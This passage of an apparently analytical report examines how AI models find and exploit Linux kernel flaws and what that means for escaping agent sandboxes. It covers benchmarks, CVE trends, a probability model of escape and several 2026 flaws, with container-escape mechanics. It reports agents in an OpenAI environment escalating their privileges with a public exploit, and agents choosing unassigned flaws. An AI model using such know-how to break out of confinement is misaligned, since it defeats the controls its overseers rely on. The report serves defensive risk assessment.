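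This matters for agent sandboxes because an attacker needs only one flaw. A $50,000 exploit is worth using against a bank or a government, but hardly against one developer's laptop. If an exploit costs a few thousand dollars, many more targets are worth attacking, and the attacker can reuse it on every machine with the flaw.

### Claude Mythos Preview on Linux

In April, Anthropic had reported on a month of tests with Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives fewer totals than OpenAI's report but more detail about individual flaws.

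The researchers ran agents in containers cut off from the internet, using a method close to Carlini's earlier script with two added steps. Before the search, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. After the search, another agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and important enough to keep.

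The model found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that allow writing outside permitted memory, many of which an attacker could trigger over the network. But even after several thousand scans, it had not turned any remotely triggered flaw into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

It did better as a local user. The researchers had nearly a dozen examples in which it became root by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws, with all the kernel's defences on. It needed several because one flaw often permits only one forbidden action. An attacker who can use one flaw to write to kernel memory still does not know where to write, because KASLR randomises the kernel's addresses. A second flaw that lets the attacker read kernel memory can reveal the address.

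Local attackers have an easier task than remote ones because they can make any system call their account allows, observe the results and try again. A sandboxed agent already runs code on the machine, so it's in the position of a local attacker, although its sandbox may block some of those calls. The kernel's success against remote attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it confines such an agent.

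Anthropic's "nearly a dozen" is a count of complete attacks, each of which may use several flaws, and Anthropic presented them as examples. OpenAI's 948 is a count of distinct flaws, so the two figures measure different things. The two companies' costs cannot be compared either, because Anthropic's account does not include a cost for the Linux search.

Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they mainly make an attack tedious, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They class KASLR among the defences that impose a hard barrier, but it works only while the kernel's addresses stay secret. Claude Mythos Preview found one case in which the kernel was designed to give an address to ordinary programs. Judging by OpenAI's 291 leaks, an agent will often be able to find the addresses it needs.

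### Other operating systems

FreeBSD, a Unix-like system common on servers, did worse than Linux against a remote attack. Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server (CVE-2026-4747) and wrote an exploit that gives root access, without a password, to anyone who can reach the server over the network. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours and had no human help after the first request. An outside company showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

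Two missing defences made this easier. FreeBSD does not randomise the kernel's address, so the model did not need a second flaw to find that address. FreeBSD's compiler setting also left the affected function without a check that might have caught the overflow. This supports Anthropic's explanation for the failures on Linux, although the evidence comes from only one flaw.

In the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any machine that answers ordinary internet connections. A crash does not give the attacker control, but repeated crashes can take a company's network offline. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. OpenAI's $1,280 is higher, but it paid for a working root exploit each time.

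The single run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating this as the full cost of finding the flaw, because nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. The same caution applies to any low figure that leaves out the failed runs.

The model also found flaws in closed-source systems. It reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, looked for flaws in the reconstruction, and checked them against the original. It found chains of flaws that give an ordinary user full control of desktop operating systems, flaws that give root access on smartphones, and ways to crash servers remotely. Anthropic withheld the products' names because their makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

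Keeping source code private does not prevent AI from searching a kernel for exploitable flaws. This matters for agents on macOS and Windows, whose sandboxes also depend on a shared kernel.

### A benchmark for exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested seven models on turning a known flaw into an exploit, the step after finding the flaw. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 on the Linux kernel. Each agent gets the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have, and must prove it did so by retrieving a secret that only such code can read. Another agent checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

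The kernel tasks closely resemble a confined agent's situation. The attack starts inside nsjail, a sandbox that restricts capabilities and namespaces, which runs in a virtual machine with the flawed kernel. To get the secret, the agent has to use the kernel flaw to break out of nsjail, because appearing as root in a user namespace is not enough.

The researchers first ran every task with certain protections off, then repeated the successful ones with the protections on. For the kernel, these protections were KASLR and a restriction on user namespaces, which otherwise give an unprivileged program access to more kernel code.

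| Model | Kernel tasks solved, protections off | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 |

The protections removed 24 of the 36 successes. Chance may account for part of this drop, because each task got only one attempt in each setting and the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The researchers changed both protections together, so the totals don't show how much each contributed.

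GPT-5.5, the best model on the kernel tasks, solved 11% of them without the protections and 4% with them. Wang and colleagues write that kernels are hard to exploit because other processes constantly change the layout of the kernel's memory, many flaws depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control, and a failed attempt may crash the machine and leave little information about what went wrong. An exploit for one kernel version may also fail on another.

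OpenAI's October run looks far more successful, yielding distinct root exploits for 55% of the flaws it had reproduced. Much of that gap may come from differences between the tests. In ExploitGym, the researchers chose the flaws, some of which may be impossible to exploit. OpenAI's agents could choose which code to search, and their attacks started from an ordinary account. Newer models probably also explain part of the gap, since the May 2026 benchmark paper predates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Cyber.

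The two-hour limit also lowered the scores. Given six hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing after the first 30 minutes. More time therefore helps a stronger model more, and a test with a short limit understates what such a model could do for an attacker who can wait.

The researchers estimate that GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task over the whole benchmark. That comes to about $260 for each of its 120 successes, including the cost of failed attempts. This is not an estimate of what a kernel exploit costs, because most of the successes were on ordinary programs, the protections were off, and somebody else had already found the flaws.

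The agents often succeeded by using a flaw other than the one assigned. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks but used the assigned flaw in 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview obtained it in 226 and used the assigned flaw in 157. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually noticed a more useful one nearby. In a few cases it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another. For someone trying to confine an agent, these results are as worrying as the successes with the assigned flaw, because fixing the one flaw an agent is known to be using may not stop it.

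These tests ran with the companies' safety filters off. When the researchers turned on OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked all its attempts, 88% of them before the agent used any tools. An ordinary customer would therefore have had trouble repeating the experiment. The filters don't protect against models that anyone can download, or against a company's own unreleased models, which may run without them.

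### How reliable are the numbers?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the targets, ran the tests and decided what to publish. Both companies sell the models they were testing. ExploitGym is more independent because academic researchers designed it, but employees of both companies are among its authors, and Anthropic helped produce the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can check some of the work. Linux kernel fixes are public, and maintainers had already merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws when OpenAI finished its ten-day study. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a document, for several unpublished reports. Once the reports are released, readers can use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports on various software. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's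 severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%.

There is also evidence from outside the two companies. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports that a tool called Xint Code used a language model to examine the kernel for "about an hour" and found a flaw that gives root access on many Linux distributions. One flaw does not support a total of 948, but it shows that finding a serious one does not require OpenAI's budget.

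The total also depends on how OpenAI merged duplicates. Two exploits that look different may rely on one mistake, and one patch may repair several mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that automatic grouping of kernel crashes sometimes separates crashes with the same cause and sometimes combines crashes with different causes. OpenAI's comparison of exploits and fixes may have made similar errors. Even if half of the 948 were duplicates, the cost would be about $2,560 per flaw, still below the July figure and far below a contest prize.

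A server will have fewer of these flaws if it leaves out some of the code for devices and features that a standard distribution includes. OpenAI's exploits started from an ordinary local account, which can make system calls that a well-designed sandbox blocks. A sandboxed agent will therefore be unable to reach some of the 948 flaws, and how many depends on which parts of the kernel its sandbox exposes.

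## Are more kernel vulnerabilities being disclosed, and is AI the cause?

The kernel's public list of vulnerabilities is growing, as we would expect if searches like OpenAI's are common. Linux developers fixed about 3.7 times as many listed vulnerabilities in the first eleven months of 2026 as in all of 2025. AI tools are probably the main cause, although nobody has counted how many of the flaws AI has found.

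The best-known figures come from a graph posted in August 2026 by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases and belongs to the kernel's security team. It shows the number of CVEs fixed in each release. According to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, that number stayed near 500 from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, then rose to roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), reads the same graph more cautiously and puts 7.2 above 1,500.

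The pace held after Linux 7.2. At the Kernel Recipes conference in September, Kroah-Hartman said the project was fixing 33 CVEs a day, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026). At that rate, each release would fix about 1,850 to 2,080 CVEs, since a new kernel comes out every eight or nine weeks.

Kroah-Hartman also sorts the CVEs by the year in which the fix entered the kernel. Rupture Brief Tech reports that on 30 November 2026 his table listed 9,787 for 2026 and 2,667 for 2025. An earlier version, which he posted around the turn of the year, listed 3,069 for 2024. The rise since 2024 is a little smaller, at about 3.2 times.

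Counting CVEs by publication date overstates the number for 2025 and understates the rise, because many of the CVEs assigned that year were for old fixes. Kroah-Hartman reports in *Linux in the Land of LLMs* that the project assigned about 100 CVEs a week in 2025, which would be over 5,000 in the year. In the earlier table, 4,256 of 9,746 CVEs belonged to fixes from 2023 or before.

Counts over a few days are even less reliable. In July 2026 the project published 432 CVEs in two days, which alarmed many administrators. Greg KH (2026) explained in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that he had spent part of a weekend catching up on a review queue that had built up over six weeks of conferences and holidays.

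### What a kernel CVE counts

Until 2024, outside organisations assigned the kernel's CVE numbers. Lusk estimates in *The Linux kernel wanted to be a CNA. They got their wish* that they issued roughly a hundred a year. In February 2024 the kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority, a body that can issue numbers for its own software. The total soon reached several thousand a year because the project assigned numbers to far more of its fixes.

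The kernel project assigns CVE numbers to fixes without requiring proof that an attack is possible. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that the CVE programme's definition covers any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. A bug that can crash the machine affects availability, so it can qualify. The kernel's developers deliberately err on the side of caution when deciding which fixes qualify. Lusk describes a tool that generates the entries automatically, but Greg KH says that the team reviews all of them in public.

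Most of these fixes don't matter to a given machine, because it uses only some of the kernel's drivers. Greg KH suggests comparing the files a CVE affects with the files an organisation builds into its kernel. On a normal system, this leaves about 10% of the CVEs.

In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Alsawaf (2026), a kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used several Claude models to try to judge the severity of the 481 kernel CVEs published in the first three weeks of July. The models dismissed 214 based on their descriptions and another 204 after reading the fixes. A stronger model then studied the source code for the remaining 63, dropped 36, and tried to refute its own findings about the other 27. Nine flaws made the final list, and each required particular hardware, services or settings. Alsawaf concluded that none of the 481 was a general emergency. The sorting cost about $192.

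Nine out of 481 is under 2%, which probably underestimates the exploitable share because the models analyzed the code without trying to write exploits. They also excluded some flaws for a poor reason. For example, they excluded a use-after-free in KVM, the kernel's virtualization code, because it was "already fixed upstream", which does not protect a machine that lacks the update. The report describes this flaw as real and potentially useful for gaining privileges. OpenAI's search three months later, which included writing exploits, produced root access through 948 flaws.

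Alsawaf finds that severity scores rarely pick out the flaws that matter. His example is Copy Fail, a flaw that gives root access on many Linux distributions but had a score of 7.8 out of 10. The number of CVEs is therefore a poor guide to the number of usable attacks.

### Labelling, new code or better searching?

The 2024 change in labelling cannot explain the jump in 2026. Kroah-Hartman's graph starts with Linux 6.9, which came out in May 2024, so every release on it falls under the new rules. In May 2026 the project documented which bugs it does not consider security bugs, such as those that require a maliciously crafted filesystem image. If this affected the number of CVEs, it should have reduced the count.

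The team might still have become more willing to assign CVEs to the same kinds of fix. In May, Kroah-Hartman told a columnist that he saw no "real uptick in our actual bug fixes", according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. Linux 7.0 was already out by then, with more than twice the usual number of CVEs, so if he was right, a larger share of fixes must have received CVEs. Other evidence suggests that the number of fixes did rise. In April, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the project, described a trend of "lots of small fixes" and suspected that AI tools were behind it (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.0*). By July, Kroah-Hartman was also writing that language models were finding a growing number of flaws.

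New code is an unlikely cause of the first jump. Linux 6.19 contained 14,344 commits, or individual changes (Corbet 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*), and Linux 7.0 contained 14,251, "a fairly typical number" (Corbet 2026, *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*). The number of CVEs more than doubled while the number of changes fell slightly. Linux 7.2 was the second-largest release in the kernel's history, according to Techstrong.it, but the fixes themselves accounted for some of its size.

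Many of the flaws are also old. According to gregkh, version 5.15, released in 2021, introduced the most CVEs. Of the nine flaws on Alsawaf's final list, five entered the kernel in version 6.0 or earlier, and one dates from version 3.1, released in 2011. This sample leans towards older flaws because Alsawaf's models dismissed those that affect only very recent kernels. But a recent increase in new code cannot have caused a flaw from 2011 that someone finds in 2026.

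That leaves better tools and more people searching, which are hard to separate because AI lets people search the kernel without years of experience. Linux 7.0 had a record 2,362 contributors, about 10% more than 6.19, but people can report flaws without contributing code. Duplicate reports are more informative. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who handles reports for the kernel's security team, as saying that every day two people now find the same bug using the same or slightly different tools, which he had never seen before. More people searching by hand would probably not find the same bugs so often in such a large program.

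Figures from Microsoft and Oracle support this explanation. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June update, 622 in July and 974 in September, each a record, and Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Neither company follows the kernel's labelling rules, so a change in those rules could not have caused their increases.

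On Linux, the surge in vulnerability reports began before Claude Mythos launched in April, although The Register, quoted by Slashdot, traces the surge to that launch. Tarreau dates it to the start of the year, and version 7.0 came out on 12 April, too soon for Mythos to account for its CVEs. Carlini's search with Claude Opus 4.6 showed that earlier models could already find kernel vulnerabilities.

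Direct records of AI's role are incomplete. Four CVEs in Intel's i915 graphics driver credit "AI-assisted static analysis", and Intel's security staff confirmed them. By October, 1,215 commits mentioned Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes. Developers who use AI to write a patch are supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag, but the tag is voluntary, and nobody had published a count when TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* appeared in September. A count of these tags would also miss flaws that an AI found and a person fixed.

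AI's share of the 2026 CVEs can be roughly estimated without these records. If older methods still produced about as many CVEs as in 2024 or 2025, they would account for around 3,000 of the 9,787 in 2026. The other 70% would then be due to what changed, mainly AI. The true share could be higher if AI has replaced some of the older searching, or lower if the team now labels more of its fixes as CVEs.

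### How AI reports improved

Tarreau says the security team received two or three reports a week two years ago and about ten a week in 2025. He attributes the whole increase to "AI slop", plausible-looking reports of flaws that do not exist. Kroah-Hartman gave a lower figure of about one invented report a week in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). A few people could handle the reports at either rate.

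In early 2026, the team began receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct. Kroah-Hartman noticed the change too, but said in *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* that he didn't know what had caused it. He had tried a simple prompt himself and received 60 problems with proposed fixes, about a third of which were wrong.

Reports to the security team explain only part of the rise. Even ten reports a day would total about 600 over a release cycle, including duplicates, while the number of CVEs per release has grown by 1,000 to 1,500. Most of the additional fixes must have reached the kernel by other routes, such as public mailing lists and developers' own searches.

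The best models are still wrong a quarter of the time, according to Kroah-Hartman's August 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*. Samuel (2026) summarises the same talk in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* and gives a range of a quarter to a third. Separating real bugs from false ones takes someone who knows the code well. In September, Kroah-Hartman advised assuming that half of AI-written patches are wrong and asking how the sender tested them.

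He also examined a claim that Claude Mythos had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities. He obtained the raw data, which showed that the model had started from old fixes and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. Rupture Brief Tech, drawing on LWN's report of the talk, gives this breakdown:

| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| No detail beyond a crash | 24 |
| Not a bug | 14 |
| Based on invented data | 3 |
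| Real but already fixed | 15 |
| Real and in need of attention | 26 |

The categories add up to 82, an error that Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' arithmetic. Six of the last 26 were duplicates, and seven of the remaining 20 required a malicious filesystem image. After he removed these and other cases that the kernel project does not treat as security bugs, ten fixes were left. He called these an hour of kernel development, because the project merges a little over ten patches an hour. Kernel Recipes (2026) summarized his message as "DON'T PANIC".

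That comparison leaves out the time spent finding the ten real cases among the 79. The batch is also a poor guide to what a careful search can achieve. OpenAI's agents tested their candidates and drafted patches before anyone contacted a maintainer, whereas 24 of the 79 reports contained nothing beyond a crash.

Duplicate reports waste time even when they are correct. According to Samuel, Kroah-Hartman suspects that AI services pass one user's discovery on to others who ask similar questions. A reader commenting on Samuel's article suggests instead that people are giving the same four or five models the same kinds of request. This seems more likely, since it requires no sharing between users.

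The kernel project's May 2026 rules, which Lusk quotes, tell people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers often report the same one on the same day. Reports must be short and state a verifiable impact, and the sender should propose a tested fix. The sender should also have a tested way to trigger the bug, but share it only if a maintainer asks. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these requirements.

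### Old flaws or too much work?

Kroah-Hartman sees the rise mainly as old flaws being cleared. In his slides he compares it to the arrival of fuzzers and static analysers, which also produced a wave of reports, and blames decades of underinvestment in software security. He expects a "rough 18 months". Tarreau's team had to bring in more maintainers, but he predicts much better software in the end. TechSpot (2026) notes one benefit so far, the maintainers' removal of a batch of old drivers and the whole ISDN subsystem, which supported a form of digital telephone line and contained dozens of CVEs.

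Others are struggling with the work. In May, Torvalds called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". The project has since obtained funding for a full-time developer to help with security reports, but people who review ordinary changes also have more work. In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, said he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review". Sashiko has also found about 5,000 bugs in code near the changes it was reviewing. These are recorded in a separate database that nobody has time to maintain.

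People who run Linux have a similar problem. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, argued in July that organisations can no longer assess each kernel fix separately, and that large companies with long testing procedures struggle to update every machine weekly. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that Android regularly updates billions of devices, and that other organisations can filter the list automatically.

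The two views differ partly over how long the surge in reports will last. In November, Torvalds reported a first sign that it might be easing. The lead developer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, had told him that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

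## When does a kernel flaw let an agent out of its sandbox?

Each of the 948 flaws in OpenAI's count gave root to an ordinary account on a test machine. A sandboxed agent starts from a weaker position than that account. Its filters block some system calls, and becoming root inside a container is not the same as getting out of it. A flaw lets the agent escape only if five conditions all hold:

1. The running kernel contains the flaw.
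2. Code inside the sandbox can reach it.
3. A reliable exploit exists, or someone can make one.
4. The exploit's effect extends beyond the sandbox.
5. Something inside the sandbox tries it.

### The conditions as probabilities

The chance of an escape through one flaw is the product of five probabilities. The vertical bar means "given", and each term is also conditional on all the earlier conditions holding.

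P(escape) = P(present) × P(reachable | present) × P(exploit | reachable) × P(crosses | exploit) × P(attempt | crosses)

The conditions influence one another, so each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. For example, people are much more likely to try to use a flaw after someone publishes an exploit for it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a machine has a hypothetical flaw in a little-used kernel feature, an 80% chance that the sandbox exposes the feature, a 50% chance of a working exploit, a 90% chance that the exploit reaches beyond the sandbox, and a 10% chance that something inside tries it. Multiplying these gives a 1.8% chance of an escape through this flaw. If the administrator blocks the feature but may have missed another route to it, the chance of exposure might drop from 80% to 4%. The chance of an escape then falls to 0.09%, one twentieth of what it was,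 even though blocking the feature doesn't remove the flaw from the kernel.

Blocking one feature protects much less against an agent that can try many flaws. Suppose a machine has 20 unpatched flaws. Two are in the kernel's cryptography interface, ten are in network code that an ordinary program can reach only by creating a user namespace, and eight are in core functions that every program needs. The agent tries every flaw it can reach, and each has a 10% chance of yielding an exploit that escapes the sandbox.

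| What the sandbox blocks | Flaws within reach | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 88% |
| The cryptography interface | 18 | 85% |
| New user namespaces | 10 | 65% |
| Both | 8 | 57% |

These figures are invented. The last column is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of reachable flaws, assuming the flaws are independent. Blocking a feature helps most when that feature gives access to a lot of flawed code. The eight flaws in core functions remain reachable no matter what the administrator blocks.

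Whether anything tries to escape a sandbox depends mostly on what is running in it. An agent fixing a web page has no reason to attack the kernel, but some agents have done so. On 19 July 2026, according to SecurityWeek, agents in an OpenAI environment found that their machine's kernel had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it to the machine and gained higher privileges, without having to discover anything new.

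That case also shows how easily people can misjudge whether a flaw is present. Four days later, Alsawaf published his assessment of July's kernel CVEs, in which his models had screened out the same flaw as "already fixed upstream" and unreachable on older kernels. OpenAI's machine was evidently running a kernel that lacked the fix but was new enough for the flaw to be reachable.

### Why some flaws cross between containers

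Containers have separate views of the file system, but they share much of the memory that caches its files. When a program reads a file, Linux keeps the contents in memory, in the page cache, so that later reads are faster. The whole machine shares one page cache. Containers built from the same image often use the same underlying files, so the kernel can keep a single cached copy for all of them.

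Containers can normally share files safely because a container that changes a shared file gets its own copy first. Some flaws, however, let a program alter the file's cached contents directly. Docker (2026) explains that every process using the file then sees the altered version, including processes in other containers and on the host. If one of those processes runs the altered file as a program with root privileges, the attacker's changes run with those privileges too. The namespaces are still in place but don't prevent this, because they control which files a process can name, and the other process is opening a file it is allowed to open.

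The attack changes the kernel's cached copy of a file, not the file on disk, so the original contents return when the machine restarts or the kernel drops the cached copy to free memory. According to copy.fail, the website of the team that found one of these flaws, tools that calculate a file's checksum usually read from the same cache and can detect the change while it lasts, but a later examination of the disk would find nothing wrong. This conflicts with The Record's *Dirty Frag*, which reports that standard monitoring tools cannot detect this kind of attack. Microsoft (2026) also warns that disabling the flawed feature does not undo changes an attacker has already made in the cache.

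An attacker can alter only files they can read, so this route is harder when containers share few files. Other flaws, such as those that let an attacker overwrite the kernel's own memory, don't depend on shared files.

### Five flaws from 2026

Five flaws that drew wide attention in 2026 differ most in how easily a confined program could reach them.

| Flaw | Age when it became public | Main access needed | Blocked by Docker's defaults? | Known attacks |
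|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 9 years | A socket to the cryptography interface | No, until version 29.4.3 | Yes |
| Dirty Frag | 9 years and 3 years (two flaws) | A user namespace for one, only the right module for the other | One probably yes, the other probably no | Possibly, on a small scale |
| Fragnesia | Disputed | The same module as the older Dirty Frag flaw, usually through a user namespace | Probably | None seen by 14 May |
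| GhostLock | 15 years | Ordinary threading calls | No | None reported in July |
| CVE-2026-53264 | 2 to 3 years | A user namespace and two kernel options | Probably | None reported in July |

Severity scores don't reflect these differences. Copy Fail, Fragnesia, GhostLock and one of the Dirty Frag flaws all score 7.8 out of 10. The other Dirty Frag flaw scores 8.8, although it is the harder of the two to reach from a container.

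### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) entered the kernel in 2017, in a change meant to make encryption more efficient. The flaw let an ordinary program alter the cached copy of any file the program could read. The attack did not depend on timing or on details of a particular distribution, so one short script worked on Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Amazon Linux. Its discoverers put the exploit's success rate at 100%, compared with 30% to 80% per attempt for a typical Linux root exploit.

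To exploit the flaw, an attacker only has to run code as an ordinary user, which coding agents do routinely. Infosecurity Magazine's news report on the discovery incorrectly says that the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

The accounts also differ on what AI contributed. Theori (2026), the security company behind the discovery, announced that its tool Xint Code had identified the flaw "in just one hour". On their website, the discoverers call the find "AI-assisted" and explain that Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, first suspected that the kernel's cryptography code might mishandle memory belonging to cached files. Xint Code then examined the whole cryptography subsystem in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious result. The website's version is more credible because it is more specific and gives the company's product less credit. The tool saved Lee a long search, but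 Lee had told it where to look and what kind of mistake to look for.

Lee reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. The team assigned it a CVE number on 22 April, and the discoverers made it public on 29 April. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *CVE-2026-31431* on 1 May that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA cited evidence of active exploitation. On 19 May, Im (2026) showed in *Copy Fail* that an attacker could use the flaw to get from a container to root on the host in Kubernetes.

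Default container settings did not stop it, because Docker's seccomp filter let containers open sockets to the cryptography interface, which few programs in containers need. Docker's engineers first blocked these sockets in version 29.4.2, but an older system call could still open them. That call passes its arguments as a memory address, and a seccomp filter cannot read the data stored there, so the engineers blocked the whole call. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some games.

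In version 29.4.3, Docker's engineers allowed the old call again and added a rule to the security modules AppArmor and SELinux, which check the request when the kernel creates the socket. On a machine with neither module active, the old route stayed open until the administrator updated the kernel. In terms of the formula, Docker's first fix would have brought the chance of reaching the flaw close to zero for everyone, but its drawbacks were too great. The second fix brought the chance that low only on some machines.

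### GhostLock

Docker could block Copy Fail because few programs need the feature that Copy Fail depends on. GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is in the code for futexes, which threads use to wait for one another. A sandbox that blocked futexes would break most modern programs, so Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux*, concluded that "there's no good mitigation".

GhostLock is a use-after-free that dates from Linux 2.6.39, released in 2011. It requires no capabilities and no user namespace, according to Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026). It does require one kernel option, but mainstream distributions turn that on. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux Kernel flaw* reports that ordinary threading calls are enough to trigger it. Nebula Security, which found the flaw, wrote an exploit that gains root in about five seconds, succeeds 97% of the time and can escape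 from containers.

Whittaker (2026) reports in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* that Nebula credits the discovery of GhostLock to VEGA, its AI analysis tool. Whittaker does not describe how much Nebula's researchers guided VEGA, and Nebula benefits from making the tool's role sound large. The evidence for the exploit is stronger, since Google paid $92,337 for it through kernelCTF, according to Anti-Abuse's *15-Year-Old GhostLock Kernel Bug Lets Local Users Gain Root and Escape Containers*. Anti-Abuse found no public reports of attacks using GhostLock.

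The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in May, as Private DevOps points out, and Nebula published its exploit in July. On a machine without the fix, publication changed two of the five terms, because anyone could now get a reliable exploit and more people were likely to try it. The seccomp filter could barely reduce the chance of reaching the flaw.

Solar Designer also lists three other recent futex flaws with the same severity score, including the one Carlini found with Claude Code. Solar Designer did not know whether any of the three was as bad as GhostLock. A confined agent can probably reach the same general area of code in each case, but it is unclear whether someone can turn these flaws into exploits.

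### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws that, like Copy Fail, let a program alter cached files. Stanescu (2026), in *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, explains that the flaws are in separate optional modules, pieces of code that the kernel loads when needed. One module handles ESP, a protocol that many virtual private networks use, and the other handles RxRPC, which supports the distributed file system AFS.

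According to the security advisory *Dirty Frag*, the ESP flaw dates from January 2017 and the RxRPC flaw from June 2023, and only the ESP flaw requires a user namespace. The advisory is not entirely reliable, because it implies that Copy Fail also required a user namespace, whereas Docker's engineers found that Copy Fail needed no special privileges.

Docker's default filter does not let a container create a user namespace. *Merge pull request #33108 from justincormack/revert-seccomp-sockets* shows that Docker's test suite checks for this. The default settings therefore probably kept containers from reaching the ESP flaw. But a container could probably reach the RxRPC flaw if the host had the RxRPC module, because in May Docker's engineers named only two types of socket that the filter blocks, and RxRPC was not one of them.

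It is less clear how much an attacker could do with the RxRPC flaw alone. According to The Record, Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered both flaws, said that neither is enough for a reliable attack and that the exploit combines them. Stanescu, who works on Ubuntu, treats them as independent and warns that disabling one module leaves the other flaw exploitable. If Kim is right, blocking user namespaces also makes the remaining flaw less useful. Stanescu considered a container escape possible, but nobody had published a working one.

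Dirty Frag may not be an AI discovery. The Record credits AI with helping to find Copy Fail but attributes Dirty Frag only to Kim, an independent researcher. Kim reported it on 30 April, a day after Copy Fail became public, and it became public on 7 May when someone else published an exploit. Flatreaud, in *Thoughts on Dirty Frag*, calls it a direct descendant of Copy Fail because both involve the same type of mistake. The AI-assisted discovery of Copy Fail may therefore have drawn attention to that area of the kernel.

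Microsoft saw a small number of attacks that may have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. In the case it describes, the attacker logged in remotely through an ordinary login, ran a program that gained root, and then read and deleted a web application's session files. Neither this case nor CISA's listing is evidence that anyone has used these flaws to escape an agent's sandbox.

Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) appeared on 13 May. Like the older Dirty Frag flaw, it alters cached files through the ESP code, so disabling the ESP modules blocks both. webhosting.today (2026) lists restricting user namespaces as a further defence, which suggests that Docker's defaults would have prevented code in a container from reaching the flaw. Stanescu (2026), in *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, again considered a container escape possible but knew of no public demonstration.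 Microsoft had seen no attacks by 14 May.

Fragnesia's age is in dispute. Kim argued that the patch for Dirty Frag, dated 5 May, had accidentally opened the path to Fragnesia, which would make the flaw about nine days old. The discoverers wrote that Fragnesia affected every version affected by Dirty Frag, which would mean it predates the patch. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, asked which account was correct.

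Ubuntu's advisories do not fit either account well. They list some older kernels as affected by Dirty Frag but not by Fragnesia, which contradicts the discoverers' account. But one Ubuntu update fixed both flaws, so Ubuntu's earlier kernels should not have contained the patch that Kim blames, yet Ubuntu lists many of them as affected by Fragnesia. Ubuntu may have listed them out of caution. Which account is right matters to anyone estimating whether a machine has Fragnesia, because on Kim's account only machines that had installed the previous fix were at risk.

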